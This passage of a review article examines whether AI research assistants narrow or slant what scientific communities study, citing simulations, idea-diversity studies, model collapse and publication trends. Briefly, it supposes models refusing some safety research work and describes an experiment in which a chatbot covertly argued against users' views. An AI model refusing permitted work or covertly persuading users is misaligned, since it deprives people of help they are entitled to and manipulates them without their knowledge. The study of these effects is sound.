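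Uniform advice brought substantial early gains whatever the scientists' skills, but it was more likely to harm more capable communities in the long run. When each scientist could change only 5 of the 20 choices on their own, the community kept a small benefit to the end, but when each could change 15, the early gains often turned into losses because the scientists would have explored the landscape well without help.

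Some of the same researchers reported more pessimistic results in an earlier simulation, *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025). In some rounds, simulated scientists asked an AI for advice instead of exploring. Communities whose AI gave everyone the same advice did worst at every setting tried. Late in a run, the advice would usually have made a scientist's project worse, so scientists kept rejecting it and losing the round. The earlier study did not vary how separable the problem was, while the later one found benefits only on highly separable problems.

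### What the simulation leaves out

Some of the simulation's omissions probably make the AI look safer than it is. The simulated scientists see immediately how good a suggestion is, so a plausible but bad idea can set them back only one round. Real researchers may need years to find out, and Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in practice.

The most important omission can instead make the simulation overstate the harm of uniform advice. The uniform AI can only pass on what the most successful scientist is already doing, so it can't find a solution that no member has. Current models sometimes can, as GPT-5.4 did on Liam Price's Erdős problem. On the bee landscape, an AI like that might tell everyone to study forage on farms for four summers, and the field would gain even though every team got the same advice. The simulation is therefore a better model of assistants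 that summarize current best practice than of AI that makes discoveries. A community could still crowd onto an AI's discovery and miss something better, but it would at least have left its old peak.

The model also leaves out some forces that keep real fields diverse. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that rewarding whoever succeeds first encourages some scientists to work on less popular approaches. In the simulation, nobody gains by being first. Nearly every simulated community, with or without AI, ends up with all 100 scientists on a single project within 100 rounds. Real fields rarely agree so completely, and new people keep joining them, so they have more chances to recover. The kind of advice matters too. Randomizing among the best projects helped only on separable problems, while personalizing the advice helped on other problems as well.

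### When AI output shapes the next answer

The narrowing might also reinforce itself, because researchers write papers with an assistant's help, later models learn from those papers, and current assistants look them up. In 2024 Peterson called the possible result "knowledge collapse". *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition, which begins with a "progressive narrowing over time (or across technological iterations)". The paper attributes the danger mainly to convenience. As asking an AI system becomes easier than using alternatives such as a library, people encounter fewer views outside the narrow set the system offers.

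How far this loop goes depends on how much independent work continues. Suppose, as in the earlier rough illustration, that training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results. The first model learns from the bee researchers' own views, in which mites have a 35% share. Researchers then write new papers, and the next model learns only from those. The table shows the share of papers about mites if all papers follow the assistant's suggestions, and if half do and the rest follow the researchers' original views.

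| Set of papers | All follow the assistant | Half follow the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 44% |
| Second | 80% | 52% |
| Third | 98% | 58% |
| In the long run | 100% | 63% |

If every paper follows the assistant, the other four explanations disappear. If half the papers stay independent, the narrowing stops with mites at 63% and forage at 8% instead of 15%, which is still a serious distortion. This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the independent researchers never change their minds after reading the other half of the literature.

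Laboratory experiments have confirmed part of this loop, the loss of rarer kinds of output, which researchers call model collapse. The loop doesn't always require retraining, because many assistants search the web for documents before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a model's responses collapsed when it retrieved documents it had written itself.

People can feed an AI model's choices back into the sources it draws on without publishing any AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies of all time and then writes an article about them. A program that detects AI writing would find nothing, but the article would still pass on the model's choices. Something similar already happens when writers all rely on Google's top results, though AI makes such articles much easier to produce. A bee researcher who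 wrote every sentence of a review article but took its outline from an AI assistant would have the same effect.

Later simulations suggest that the outcome depends on how people and models behave. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) states its main finding in its title. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another simulation, by Collins and colleagues (2026), in which people can learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI system that follows the population's average. It builds on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying, even when it takes little effort, need not make a population better off in the long run, because copiers depend on others to keep knowledge up to date. The paradox remained when the AI system was added, but disappeared when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. This remedy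 works only where people can tell that an answer has failed. Collins and colleagues did not simulate models learning from other models' output, the process that defines model collapse.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the more alarming models are. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes one in which people stop adding to shared knowledge because AI does the work they would otherwise do. Whether knowledge collapses in that model depends on how sharply people cut their own effort in response to AI, which the model's creators did not measure. The model also assumes that the categories of knowledge never change and that AI cannot create general knowledge. AI's recent proofs in mathematics make the second assumption very hard to defend. The paper still accepts that the risk is real, because people who rely on shared knowledge without adding to it leave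 less for everyone else.

Research has some protection that movie lists lack, because its literature gains new measurements every year that didn't come from a model. If an assistant exaggerates the damage that mites do, new mite counts can correct it. But mite counts don't measure the damage from poor forage, and if assistants keep recommending research on mites, few people will collect data on forage.

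## How AI suggestions shift what a community works on

A set of suggestions is narrow if it contains few different ideas. It is slanted if it contains more of some kinds of idea, and fewer of others, than the community would have come up with by itself. Suppose an assistant steers 10 of the 100 bee researchers toward studying mites, 20 toward pesticides, 20 toward a virus, 15 toward forage and 35 toward inbreeding. By themselves, 35 would have chosen mites and 10 inbreeding, with the other shares unchanged. The suggestions are as varied as the researchers' own ideas, but they give the field different priorities. The suggestions would instead be narrow if the assistant kept the original balance between the five causes but told everyone who studies mites to count them in the same way.

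A slant in the AI's suggestions matters more than narrowness for the fifth step, the shift in priorities. A community can't correct a slant by asking the same assistant for more ideas, because those will lean the same way. But a slant is a departure from what people would have done without the AI, and people follow fashions too, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

### Old questions and new methods

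In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They used five language models in five setups. The simplest was a single request, and the most elaborate was a tournament in which AI agents proposed, ranked and reworked competing hypotheses. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Tang and Yang instructed the models to be original, and in one setup they requested an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

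| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The distances come from embeddings, and a larger distance means the texts are less similar. In the first row, the human papers are the starting papers. In the other rows, they are later papers that cite at least one of the five.

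The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields that didn't show this narrowing. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model of the five, produced the narrowest range of ideas, about 11% less spread out than the human papers. Systems that could search for more literature produced ideas that were further from their starting papers but no closer to the topics that people went on to study.

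Each of these measures has a weakness. An idea that draws on five papers tends to lie between them, and these midpoints are closer to one another than the papers are. People's ideas might therefore look narrower too if they had to build on five papers at once. The second row has a similar problem, because a later human paper needs to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing.

Tang and Yang's keyword measure counts the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers the following year, so a low score means that the AI ideas missed topics that became popular, whether or not those topics were important. Someone who worries about crowding might even welcome a low score. But the AI ideas also stayed close to older papers, which suggests that they were behind the trend rather than ahead of it.

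The citation score is the weakest of the four. An idea that hasn't been carried out has no citations, so Tang and Yang used the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, the neighbors' average had a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own score, and so explained about 2% of the differences in rank. They also compared the AI ideas' neighbors with the later papers themselves, when it would have been fairer to compare them with those papers' neighbors. They found no citation gap for GPT-5.4.

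A better sign of slant is that only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. An assistant that behaved this way with bee research would keep the question of how mites kill colonies and suggest a new way to measure it. A language model sorted the ideas into questions and methods. The figures compare the ideas with the starting papers, and many later papers by humans probably keep the old questions too.

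### Ideas that connect other ideas

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. For each of 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine other models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea. A model classified every idea by the reason for doing the work and the way of doing it, with seven categories for each. Its classifications closely matched those of two of the researchers on a test set of 150 papers.

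The models proposed bridging ideas, which start from the complaint that separate lines of work ought to be connected, much more often than people did. These made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the sentences for two of the models and 2.4% of people's. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' sentences and 9.1% of people's. For example, a model might suggest that a bee researcher integrate mite counts, pesticide records and forage maps in one framework, while a colleague might suggest replacing a counting method that misses the mites hidden in sealed brood cells.

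A model's ideas can be good individually and still be slanted as a set. The sorting model scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones, but Claude also proposed far too many bridges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest of the nine models to people in its reasons for doing the work, but about 35% of its ideas would still have had to change category to match the human proportions.

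Two models moved slightly further from the human pattern when they also received summaries of the full papers. Letting models reason before answering worsened the slant toward bridging ideas, raising their share from 49.7% to 71.1% in one small model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in a stronger one.

This seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models propose more varied hypotheses. Both results could be right, because Bao's team measured how much the texts differed, while Chen's team counted kinds of idea. If a model connects mites with forage in one answer and viruses with pesticides in the next, the texts differ but the kind of idea is the same. Chen's team also tested reasoning in only two models.

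The main objection to the comparison is that the task encourages bridging. The models were given a handful of papers and told to look for gaps across them. The human researchers may have started from a failed experiment or a conversation, and the list of papers that inspired them was reconstructed later. People given the same list and instruction might also have proposed connecting things. Peer review may also widen the gap, since the human ideas are those that reviewers accepted, and many bridging papers may have been rejected. Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the prompt, but rewording doesn't change the task. The slant is probably smaller when a researcher brings an assistant a specific problem.

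### How far a slant carries into the field

Suppose that 12% of a community's projects are bridging projects, and that 40% of its members start taking their topics from a model that proposes bridging ideas 55% of the time. The new share is

(0.6 × 12%) + (0.4 × 55%) ≈ 29%

Bridging projects have more than doubled, although most members never asked the model anything. Other kinds of project must therefore make up a smaller share of the total. If 9.1% of projects used to replace a faulty part of some method, and the model proposes such projects 0.9% of the time, their share falls to about 5.8%, a drop of more than a third.

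The calculation assumes that users take up ideas in the proportions the model offers, without filtering them. The next table shows what happens if they filter.

| How readily users take up a bridging idea, compared with any other | Bridging share among users | Bridging share in the community |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as readily | 71% | 36% |
| Equally readily | 55% | 29% |
| Half as readily | 38% | 22% |
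| One-ninth as readily | 12% | 12% |

Moderate skepticism therefore removes less than half of the shift. To cancel it entirely, users would have to be nine times as likely to take up any other kind of idea as a bridging one. It is unclear whether real users are skeptical at all. Scientists prefer hypotheses that resemble their own, which might lead those who rarely produce bridging ideas to reject them. But scientists also prefer probable hypotheses, and a combination of two established findings can seem very probable.

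A slant should also be easier to notice than a loss of variety. A slant grows in direct proportion to use, while in the formula by Nguyen and colleagues, variety hardly changes until a large part of the population uses the same system. If only 10% of the community takes topics from the model, the share of bridging projects rises from 12% to about 16%. A field that sorted its new projects by kind every year might see this rise long before it detected that its ideas were becoming more alike.

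### What the suggestions leave out

Null hypotheses are the clearest example of an idea that models neglect. In Bao and colleagues' results, models propose them less often than scientists do, though the abstract says that no model proposes them spontaneously. The absence of an effect is interesting when other researchers had reason to expect one. The two systems that search the web at length could have looked up those reasons, but even they rarely suggested that there might be no effect.

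Bao and colleagues point out that AI could add to the loss from unpublished null results if it doesn't suggest null hypotheses, because studies that nobody proposes never start. For the bee researchers, a useful null hypothesis might be that inbreeding makes no difference to winter losses. If it held up, ten people could move to other causes. A field whose assistants always propose that something matters will add causes to its list more easily than it removes them. Researchers should be able to fix this easily by asking for null hypotheses, but they will only ask if they notice that these are missing.

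To look for omissions in AI suggestions, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals using only the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of computing. They compared these proposals with what people did next, using 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026. As a baseline, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The AI proposals matched those papers about 26% as well in the literature they cited and 18% as well in their ideas.

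When the agents could choose freely, many chose the same tasks. In the area of automated research, agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on 36 different tasks, while an equal number of human papers covered 200. Showing the agents which topics were popular raised their number only to 39. Assigning each agent a topic raised it to 125, and also letting them see earlier proposals raised it to 192.

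This extra breadth hardly increased the number of human ideas that the agents matched. The agents matched the problems people worked on much more often than the approaches people took. Human papers also match one another less on approaches than on problems, so part of this difference is not due to AI. Still, the difference fits Tang and Yang's result that the AI ideas mostly kept the old questions and changed the methods.

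An AI proposal that no human paper resembles could be a poor idea or an opportunity that people have overlooked. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers judge 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, reviewers gave AI proposals with no human counterpart 47 and papers with no AI counterpart 72, a gap of 25 points. The gap was only 15 points where a proposal and a paper matched. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

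The reviews only weakly support that conclusion. Reviewers labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. They were also predicting success, which the reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiments did badly. The human papers described finished work, so their writers already knew whether the methods had worked.

This measure is demanding because researchers in 2026 could respond to that year's news and to one another, while the agents could search nothing published after 2025. It also reflects agreement with the community more than quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the test, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. A model that perfectly predicted a field's next papers would get a perfect score without ever suggesting anything the field was about to miss.

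### When some work becomes cheaper

AI can shift priorities without suggesting any topic, because it speeds up some work much more than other work. For example, a mite study and a forage study might each take 12 months. Counting mites in photographs and analyzing the counts takes eight months of the mite study. Similar tasks take two months of the forage study, and the rest is fieldwork. If AI does the counting and analysis four times as fast, the mite study takes six months and the forage study takes 10.5. In seven years, a researcher could finish seven studies of either kind without AI, or 14 mite studies or eight forage studies with it.

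Messeri and Crockett told Scientific American that this rise in productivity contributes to the monoculture of knowing. Research can shift toward mites even if nobody believes they matter more, because a researcher who thinks the two causes equally important and wants to publish has a good reason to choose mites.

Bisht and colleagues connect this with the McNamara fallacy, named after a US defense secretary who relied heavily on numbers during the Vietnam War. Institutions that commit it first measure what is easy to measure. They then disregard what they can't measure, presume it is unimportant, and finally act as if it didn't exist. Machine learning encourages the first step because it needs a number to optimize, such as an error rate or a score, and usually a lot of tidy data.

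Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes. A system called MatterGen can propose new materials that should have a property the user specifies, such as high ionic conductivity, which means that charged atoms move through the material easily. But a battery also needs a material that factories can make in bulk, that stays stable where it touches other parts and that people can recycle. Someone has to judge which of these problems is holding batteries back. Bisht and colleagues think that much AI research skips this judgment. They call the pattern "technology-push", in which researchers start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. The alternative is "demand-pull", in which researchers start with what people need.

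A preference for measurable problems is sometimes justified, since people catch convincing but wrong ideas sooner when results are easy to check. The harm depends on how important the neglected questions are, which is hard for a field to judge once it has stopped studying them.

### How institutions can reinforce the shift

When one topic is temporarily easier to study than another, institutions can make that advantage permanent through decisions that each make sense to the person making them. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer the mite researcher with 14 to the forage researcher with 8, even if both worked equally hard. The new professor trains students to study mites. Their work produces more mite photographs, which developers use to improve the counting software, and mite studies become even easier.

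Research about AI itself may gain in the same way. Bisht and colleagues note that the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency are already funding work on autonomous AI researchers. AI assistants may add to the demand. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly ranked AI first when they recommended options in several domains. Assistants could therefore steer both students choosing what to study and officials choosing what to fund toward AI. That advice may be sound, given how fast the technology is improving, and we can't tell how much of the preference is bias without knowing the right ranking.

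The case for this loop rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Its individual steps are familiar from other technologies, but nobody has traced the whole loop in a single field. Changes in the mix of published papers could at least show whether fields are moving in the expected direction.

### The AI safety community as a case

The AI safety community, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, has reason to worry about its own habits. Many of its members use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and some also ask assistants for advice on theory. Safety researchers sometimes call the resulting danger "attention capture". The argument goes like this:

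1. Researchers give less attention to work that the models refuse to do or do badly.
2. What the models do well becomes what the community does well, because anyone who works against the tools looks slow.
3. If the models lean toward certain methods or interpretations, these gradually become the community's default views.
4. Everyone drifts in the same direction because everyone uses the same few models.

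As an example of the third step, an AI model might favor the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks store concepts as directions in a mathematical space. Researchers who used that model to plan experiments and interpret the results could come to treat the hypothesis as settled without deciding to.

People who make this argument have called the drift a forced information cascade, although it would happen even if researchers couldn't see one another's choices. A related argument concerns hiring rather than the models' advice. As AI products become more capable, companies hire safety researchers to work on them. That work is absorbing and increasingly important, but it leaves fewer people to ask whether the field's basic assumptions are right.

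An academic in the field has described a day-long meeting where researchers gathered to think up ideas for a joint grant proposal on AI safety. The lead researcher presented ten ideas from ChatGPT and asked everyone to start from those. Anyone who offered a new idea was told that the ideas were already fixed, and the final document was almost the same as ChatGPT's first answer. According to the academic, the ideas were about six years out of date, other teams had already carried them out, and they focused on America although the project was European, but the project was funded. The academic also reports a wider decline in original proposals, with more and more proposals covering well-worn themes such as transparency and fairness.

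A reply to this complaint accepted that the day had gone badly but blamed how the group had used AI. It argued that people should think for themselves first, treat an assistant's answer as a rough impression with no authority, and expect group leaders to encourage unusual ideas. It also defended AI as a critic, because AI can immediately find a flaw in an argument that a colleague might take days to find.

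The attention-capture argument and the grant-writing story both rest on testimony from people who know the field. Nobody counted proposals before and after the community took up AI, and the story has only one witness. The lead researcher's behavior could also explain the story. The researcher stated a preference at the start and closed off alternatives, and laboratory studies of groupthink have found this kind of directive leadership harmful. Ten ideas from the leader's own notebook might have had the same effect. ChatGPT's contribution was that the leader needed almost no effort to get ten presentable ideas to impose on the group.

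Some measured evidence supports the argument's premise that AI helps with some kinds of safety work more than others. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, using benchmarks to score the results. For deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

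AI is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI-written safety proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score the proposals again. Baig et al. kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Fable 5. Most models were hard to distinguish from chance, partly because 92 pairs are too few for precise estimates. When two proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

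Researchers' own judgment was a weak standard to begin with, as their agreement with one another before the discussions was about 53%. This could make the community easier to sway, since people who are unsure which of two directions is better may well choose the one their tools make faster. But neither experiment tracked what researchers went on to study, so it remains untested whether faster work changes what the community pays attention to.

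### Whether a hidden slant changes minds

The strongest evidence that an assistant's slant does not slowly reshape its users' views comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

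In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies but sees no evidence that it does so elsewhere. If AI persuasion rarely works outside experiments, the third step of the attention-capture argument looks doubtful for researchers with firm views. For example, a forage specialist who uses an assistant to tidy up code probably won't switch to studying mites because the assistant occasionally mentions them.

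The experiment is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot for a topic. Its participants already had an opinion, and the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues argue that ordinary experiments exaggerate the political danger because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But a researcher who asks what to work on next has chosen to start such a conversation, and may have no prior opinion that would make them harder to persuade.

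A slanted assistant can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. In the *Reactive Writers* experiment, people wrote more about the topics their assistant raised more often. Someone can think five causes of bee deaths are equally likely and still study the one an assistant mentioned first. Assistants also shift what people work on by making some work easier, which affects even people who ignore the assistant's opinions and only use it to count mites.

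If this is right, a slant in the suggestions should most affect people choosing a direction for the first time, such as doctoral students, newcomers from other fields and funders setting up a program. There may be few of them in any one year, but their choices last. A student who asks an assistant for a thesis topic may spend four years on the suggested topic and then work in the same specialty for another thirty.

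## Whether published research has already narrowed

If AI suggestions are already changing what researchers study, published papers should eventually look different. Several large studies have looked for such changes. Some found narrower topics and more repetition, while others found little change or even more exploration. This evidence is indirect because none of the studies recorded which papers began with an AI-suggested idea.

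### Papers that use AI methods

The best-known result comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and the later papers that cited them cited one another 22% less.

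Most of the AI in the study is older than chatbots, so the study isn't direct evidence about suggested ideas. The most common tools classified images and found patterns in data. A bee researcher who trained software to count mites in photographs would count as an AI user, but one who asked ChatGPT which cause to study probably wouldn't. Hao and colleagues saw similar patterns in the most recent years, when language models were available, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

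They measured the range of topics with embeddings of each paper's title and abstract. If **p**ᵢ is the embedding of paper *i* and **c** is the average of all the embeddings in a set, the set's "knowledge extent" is

KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

The knowledge extent of a set of papers is the distance from their average to the paper farthest from it. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, compared the two samples' knowledge extents, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

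The 4.63% is therefore a difference between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't show that any field shrank over time, although the abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to narrow a whole field by much. For a rough estimate, assume that AI papers differ from one another 4.63% less than other papers do, and that an AI paper differs from a non-AI paper as much as two non-AI papers differ from each other. A field in which 10% of papers used AI would then lose less than 0.05% of its variety, according to Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

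The engagement figure also has to be read carefully. If ten papers cite the same mite study, they form 45 pairs. If the later paper cites the earlier one in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%, and a 22% drop would leave about seven such pairs. Hao and colleagues interpret low engagement as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work. Engagement could also be low because people in unrelated fields cite the same useful tool and have no reason to cite one another. Papers that cited an AI paper did cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited other work.

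Some of the productivity gap may also arise because scientists who publish more are more likely to be counted as AI users. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of at least one AI paper, compared with 2% for a scientist with three. AI users would then look more productive even if AI didn't help them. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

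Their explanation for the narrower range is more convincing. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding. This fits the idea that AI shifts priorities by making some work easier. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), which examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. The AI-based research relied more on standard statistical methods, which suggests that AI often helped people do familiar kinds of analysis.

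### Fewer null results after ChatGPT

Besides surveying scientists, Bao and colleagues analyzed 39 million papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. A program checked every sentence of each abstract for a null result. On average, 74% of papers in medicine and 77% in social science reported no null results. That share had been falling, plausibly because of reforms such as registering a study's plan in advance. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine, where AI use is more common. Bao and colleagues say the rise undid a decade of progress.

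They also measured the average distance of each year's papers from the center of their field. In medicine, this spread grew at first after ChatGPT's release and then shrank. The center also moved away from its 2010 position faster than before. We'd expect the spread to grow and then shrink if an assistant's ideas are unusual while few people use it and common once many do. But the COVID-19 pandemic could also have changed both measures, because much of medical research turned to one disease and then away from it.

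The fall in null results fits the finding that models rarely propose null hypotheses, but a change in how abstracts are written could explain some of it. The program detects null results partly from wording such as "no effect". If an assistant edits a bee researcher's abstract and changes "we found no effect of inbreeding" to "inbred and outbred colonies had comparable losses", the program may miss the null result. If the assistant cuts the sentence, the abstract loses the result even though the study hasn't changed.

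Null results could also disappear because AI saves time. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model a researcher who first finds out how valuable a project is and then decides whether to finish it. Finishing a project of value *v* for a time *t* brings a benefit of *v* × *u*(*t*), where *u* rises toward 1 as the work becomes more thorough. The researcher chooses the *t* that maximizes

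*v* × *u*(*t*) − λ*t*

where λ is what each unit of time could earn on other projects. If no *t* makes the result positive, the researcher abandons the project.

A simplified example shows how AI can narrow published research by speeding up the early stage of projects. Half of a researcher's projects are worth 10 points, and the other half, which produce null results, are worth 4. It takes six months to find out which kind a project is and six more to finish it. Finishing every project earns 7 points a year, and dropping the null results earns 6.7. If AI cuts the early stage to two months, finishing every project earns 10.5 points a year and dropping the null results earns 12. The researcher now earns more by dropping every null result, so those results disappear from the published record even though none of the ideas came from AI.

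If AI mainly speeds up the writing instead, the model of Duede and colleagues predicts the opposite effect, with researchers publishing more of their weaker projects. The model isn't based on data, so it can't show which effect is larger, but it does show that a fall in null results could have a cause other than the ideas that assistants suggest.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. Most of the trends they tested continued much as before after 2022. The clearest change was in individual words. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore", while 199 declined, including "good". Scientific terms continued to make up a growing share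 of papers' vocabulary in all five disciplines.

To measure topic diversity, Bekkerman and colleagues took random pairs of papers from each year and compared how often each paper used various scientific terms. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. Computer science papers grew more alike throughout the period, as the field concentrated on deep learning and later generative AI. The trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. The similarity among papers in mathematics and physics hardly changed.

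Research in the health and life sciences seemed to narrow much faster after 2022, mostly because papers shared more boilerplate. Journals had been standardizing their statements about licenses, conflicts of interest and each author's role, so papers on unrelated subjects increasingly contained the same phrases. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

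But the filter may remove too much. Its list includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", which also appear in descriptions of the research itself, so it could hide real convergence in methods. Some narrowing also remained in health sciences after filtering. The evidence favored a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but without the 2025 data it slightly favored no acceleration.

When Bekkerman and colleagues placed the possible break in 2023 instead of 2022, the faster decline in health sciences was statistically significant. They attribute this to the time biomedical papers take to be published. But we would also see a delayed change if AI were starting to narrow the field. With only three years of papers after ChatGPT's release, it's too early to know whether 2025 was an odd year or the start of a trend.

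### More passages that resemble recent work

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found a much larger change by comparing passages instead of whole papers. For each of eight fields, they took 300 papers a year from 2015 to 2025 and compared them with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Because the comparison set stayed the same size, growth in the literature couldn't produce more matches by itself. Two passages matched if their embeddings were very similar and they shared at least six distinctive terms but no identical run of five words.

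The share of text that matched recent work rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one match. The share nearly doubled in a second database. One paper cited the other in only about 5% of the matched pairs, so most of the repetition was not acknowledged borrowing. The rise started in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have started it but may have sped it up.

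Doron-Arad and Mossel also found 139 pairs of passages in 2025 that made essentially the same scientific claim, more than five times the annual average for 2015–2020. This increase is hard to interpret because they looked for these pairs only among passages that already matched. If assistants lead people to phrase the same claim more similarly, the count will rise even if people repeat one another's claims no more often than before.

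This result is compatible with the steady trends that Bekkerman and colleagues report. Two papers picked at random can remain as different as ever, on average, even if more papers closely resemble another paper. Even in 2025, almost 99% of the text matched nothing in the comparison sample. The literature seems to have become more repetitive in places, but that doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed.

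### Signs of wider exploration

Other studies found that researchers have become more adventurous since 2022. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) up to June 2024. They identified AI-assisted writing from the wording of abstracts. After researchers began using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60% relative to similar non-users, depending on the preprint server. The AI users also cited more books and slightly newer papers, and showed no greater preference for famous work.

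Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, which gave Kusumegi and colleagues a better test. They compared what visitors from Bing and visitors from Google then read on the preprint server arXiv. Bing users opened books 26% more often and also turned to newer and less-cited papers. Researchers didn't choose when the chatbot arrived, so the result depends less on which kinds of people adopt AI.

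But researchers can read more widely without choosing more unusual topics. The study also didn't measure whether different Bing users found different papers.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, come closer to measuring a whole community. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. Papers in major fields also spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics, and scientists who left the same home field went to a wider range of other fields.

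Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing explored more, but they had already done so before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues think that exploratory scientists were more likely to take up AI, and that AI may then have reinforced the habit.

Work within teams also changed after 2022. In 137,120 papers with statements of who did what, contributors reported fewer kinds of task and shared fewer tasks with their coauthors. Software and validation work became more common, while conceptual roles became less common. If fewer team members help form ideas, fewer may be able to question a plausible suggestion, though nobody has tested this.

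*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), a smaller study, appears to contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that researchers in non-English-speaking low- and middle-income countries moved furthest from the literature they used to cite. In its sample of 13,847 articles about how organizations use computing, abstracts from institutions in countries where English is not dominant became less novel after 2022 relative to those from English-dominant countries. Both findings could be true, since a scientist can enter a new field and describe the work in more conventional language.

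### Why the results differ

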